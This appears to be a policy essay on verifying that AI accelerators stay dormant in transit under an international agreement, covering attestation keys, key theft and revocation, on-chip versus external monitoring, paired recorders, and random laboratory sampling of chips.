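Researchers have broken deployed attestation systems by gaining physical access to the hardware, and chips in transit are exposed to such access. The damage depends on which key an attacker obtains. NVIDIA gives every GPU its own identity key, so an attacker who extracts one can impersonate only that GPU. Theft of the firmware signing key or the root certificate's private key would compromise every chip that relies on it.

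A stolen identity key produces valid signatures, so inspectors would notice the theft only through contradictions. For example, one accelerator might appear to answer from two places on the same day, or sign two reports with the same boot count but different boot seeds, though a careful thief would avoid both.

Discovering a leak also casts doubt on old evidence. Suppose that in March NVIDIA learns that someone extracted an accelerator's key sometime after the previous September. Every report signed with that key since September is now doubtful, including those used to clear a shipment in January. The September report is still reliable if someone can show that it existed in September. Two governments can show this if each files a dated copy of every report on the day it arrives, but a copy produced later from the sender's own archive is not proof.

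Revoking the certificate stops the fraud but leaves the accelerator unable to prove its identity. The key is stored in fuses that nobody can reset, so inspectors would have to track that chip by seal and serial number. A sender with something to hide might welcome a report that its chips' keys had leaked, because the leak would give it an excuse for a suspicious reading. The agreement should therefore treat a compromised key like any other gap in the record and leave the journey's chip-hours on the sender's account.

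### Trusting the chip, or watching it from outside

Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements disagree about how far to rely on evidence from the chip itself. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, propose six largely independent layers of verification, one of which is security features built into the chip. Two more use equipment outside the chip: network taps that copy the data accelerators exchange, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use. The other three depend on whistleblowers, staff interviews, and intelligence agencies.

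Of the six layers, the on-chip layer offers the most transparency, and Baker and colleagues think it could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Some versions are already common because customers want them for ordinary security. Its drawbacks are unsolved technical problems, suppliers that the verifier does not trust, and the possibility that states would have to replace insecure chips. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around both the on-chip layer and the external devices until research makes substantial progress.

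Cankaya's draft aims to avoid the need for mutually trusted chips. Network taps in a data center record what the accelerators do and give the verifier only signed hashes of the data, which stays with the operator. The verifier can later pick random samples, and the operator has to feed the matching data into an isolated machine that releases only the kind of answer the parties agreed on in advance. Each side distrusts any digital chip not made and assembled in its own country, even after inspecting it. It also distrusts foreign software unless someone can formally verify it.

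Trusted execution environments, the family of technologies that includes confidential-computing mode, could let a state prove something about a workload without revealing the model or the data, which matters a great deal to governments that fear espionage. Baker and colleagues list them among the features that an on-chip layer could use, while Cankaya treats them as the standard example of a guarantee that depends on trust in the supply chain. Both descriptions are accurate, and the choice between them depends on whether the verifier trusts the supplier.

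The taps in Cankaya's design monitor data centers, so they can't show whether accelerators stay dormant during a shipment. If someone ran the chips in a rented building on the way, the taps at both ends would not detect it. The draft partly addresses this by making physical monitoring by cameras, sensors or vetted guards a condition of the whole scheme, since guards could travel with the pallet. That is feasible for a large, rare shipment but burdensome for every accelerator sent away for repair.

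Supporters of on-chip records are right that a signed boot count travels with the chip, takes almost no effort to read, and doesn't require anyone to accompany the shipment. But it can't prove dormancy on its own to a reader who distrusts the chip's maker. Cankaya objects only to using signing keys and seals as the sole line of defense. Both camps could accept a signed count alongside a seal, but they would disagree about which should settle a dispute.

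### Open designs and shared keys

Publishing the firmware is the most direct remedy for distrust of its author. Baker and colleagues call for open, heavily vetted hardware designs for secure boot and confidential computing, and for chip makers to adopt them. They also want a way to scan a finished chip and check that its layout matches the published design. All of these steps matter for a dormancy check, because published code is evidence about a stored chip only if the chip's firmware has the same hash as a copy each government compiled itself, and the circuit that computes the hash matches the published design.

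NVIDIA releases the Fleet Intelligence agent as open source so that customers can see what it collects, but the agent only relays a report written by closed firmware inside the GPU. Inspecting the agent's code therefore does little to verify the report.

A company that will not publish its firmware might allow a joint inspection. Engineers from both governments could read the code at the manufacturer's offices, compile it, and leave with only the hash. The manufacturer would reasonably fear that the visitors were looking for flaws to exploit later, and the visitors would need enough skill to notice a flaw planted deliberately. An inspection could start with chips already in use, whereas Cankaya points out that new AI hardware takes years to arrive.

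Another remedy is to add a second key that NVIDIA never holds. At dispatch, each accelerator could generate a new key pair while inspectors watch and record the public key. It would then sign every report with both the new private key and the factory key, so a copy of the factory key would no longer be enough to forge a reading. Part of the mechanism already exists, since Device Ownership Transfer lets an inspectorate install its own key in a device to control which firmware runs.

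But the second key would protect against little except a manufacturer that kept a copy of the first, because both keys would be stored in the same chip and used by the same firmware. Anyone able to extract one could probably extract the other, and firmware that reports a false boot count could sign it with both keys as easily as with one.

Both governments should also have a say in revocation. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest that several parties approve any enforcement action. Withdrawing a certificate is close to an enforcement action, because it can immediately void a rival's evidence. But if both governments had to approve, a cheating government could block the revocation of a key it had stolen. A workable compromise might be that either side can suspend a certificate at once, and the chip's dormancy is counted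 as "not shown" until they agree.

### Two recorders with opposite loyalties

If no single device can satisfy both governments, each could supply its own. Cankaya recommends building monitors as several minimal devices from different supply chains and comparing their outputs. For a shipment, that could mean two separately powered recorders on each accelerator board, one from the sender's government and one from the verifier's. They would read like this:

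| Sender's recorder | Verifier's recorder | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| no power | no power | strong evidence of dormancy |
| no power | power | covert use, or a faulty or rigged verifier's device |
| power | no power | probably a fault, since a sender would hardly incriminate itself |
| power | power | the accelerator had power, and the sender owes an explanation |

If a device supplied by the sender and one supplied by the verifier both show dormancy, that is stronger evidence than two readings from one manufacturer, because the two suppliers have opposing incentives. A dishonest sender would build a device that always shows "no power", and a verifier looking for a pretext would build one that shows the opposite. When they agree on dormancy, the verifier's own device supports the sender's claim. Disagreement is harder to resolve, though a third device from a country both sides trust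 could help.

The sender also has to accept foreign electronics on its boards. Cankaya addresses this in data centers by giving the operator a copy of everything that leaves the tap to check for stolen data. A recorder in a crate could be simpler, with no radio and only a power-line sensor connecting it to the accelerator. It would collect little beyond what the verifier is already entitled to know. However, a second recorder adds no protection if someone moves the accelerator to another board.

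### Opening a few chips at random

Inspectors could also pick accelerators at random on arrival and send them to a laboratory, which would look for altered circuits or firmware. Let f be the share of chips that someone has altered and n the number the laboratory examines:

```
P(at least one altered chip in the sample) = 1 − (1 − f)^n
```

If 100 accelerators in a shipment of 10,000 were altered, a random sample of 50 would include at least one altered accelerator about 40 percent of the time, and a sample of 300 about 95 percent of the time. The laboratory might have to destroy the accelerators it examines, and 300 would be a large loss. Testing one accelerator would be enough for the pallet of thirty-two, because a cheat who wanted to use the whole set would have to alter all of them.

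A smaller sample may be enough to deter cheating. Cankaya borrows a model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which a cheat who wants to stay hidden gives up when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain. At a 40 percent chance of detection, the penalty must be more than two and a half times the gain. For a government, exposure as a treaty violator might well be that severe a penalty.

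All this assumes that the laboratory can recognize an altered chip. That is realistic for tampering in transit, because the laboratory can compare the suspect chip with an untouched one of the same model. It is much less realistic for a change that the manufacturer made to every chip it sold, because all the chips would match. The laboratory would need the true design for comparison, and Cankaya regards proving the absence of such changes in advanced chips as an unsolved problem. A laboratory also cannot detect that somebody copied a key at the factory, because copying the key does not alter the chip.

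The inspectors should choose the chips at random after the truck arrives, using a method that both sides can check. A sender who knew in advance which thirty accelerators the laboratory wanted could tamper with only the others. Rehman makes the same complaint about the Chip Security Act, whose "periodic" audits would give a company time to move incriminating equipment before the auditors came.

Even a confirmed anomaly might be the result of sabotage, a manufacturing defect or a laboratory mistake, and Cankaya cites the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons as a warning against relying too heavily on ambiguous technical signs. But if a government can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, detection stops deterring anyone. The draft proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are common, and agreeing on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure than the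 last, that ends in a finding of error or malice.
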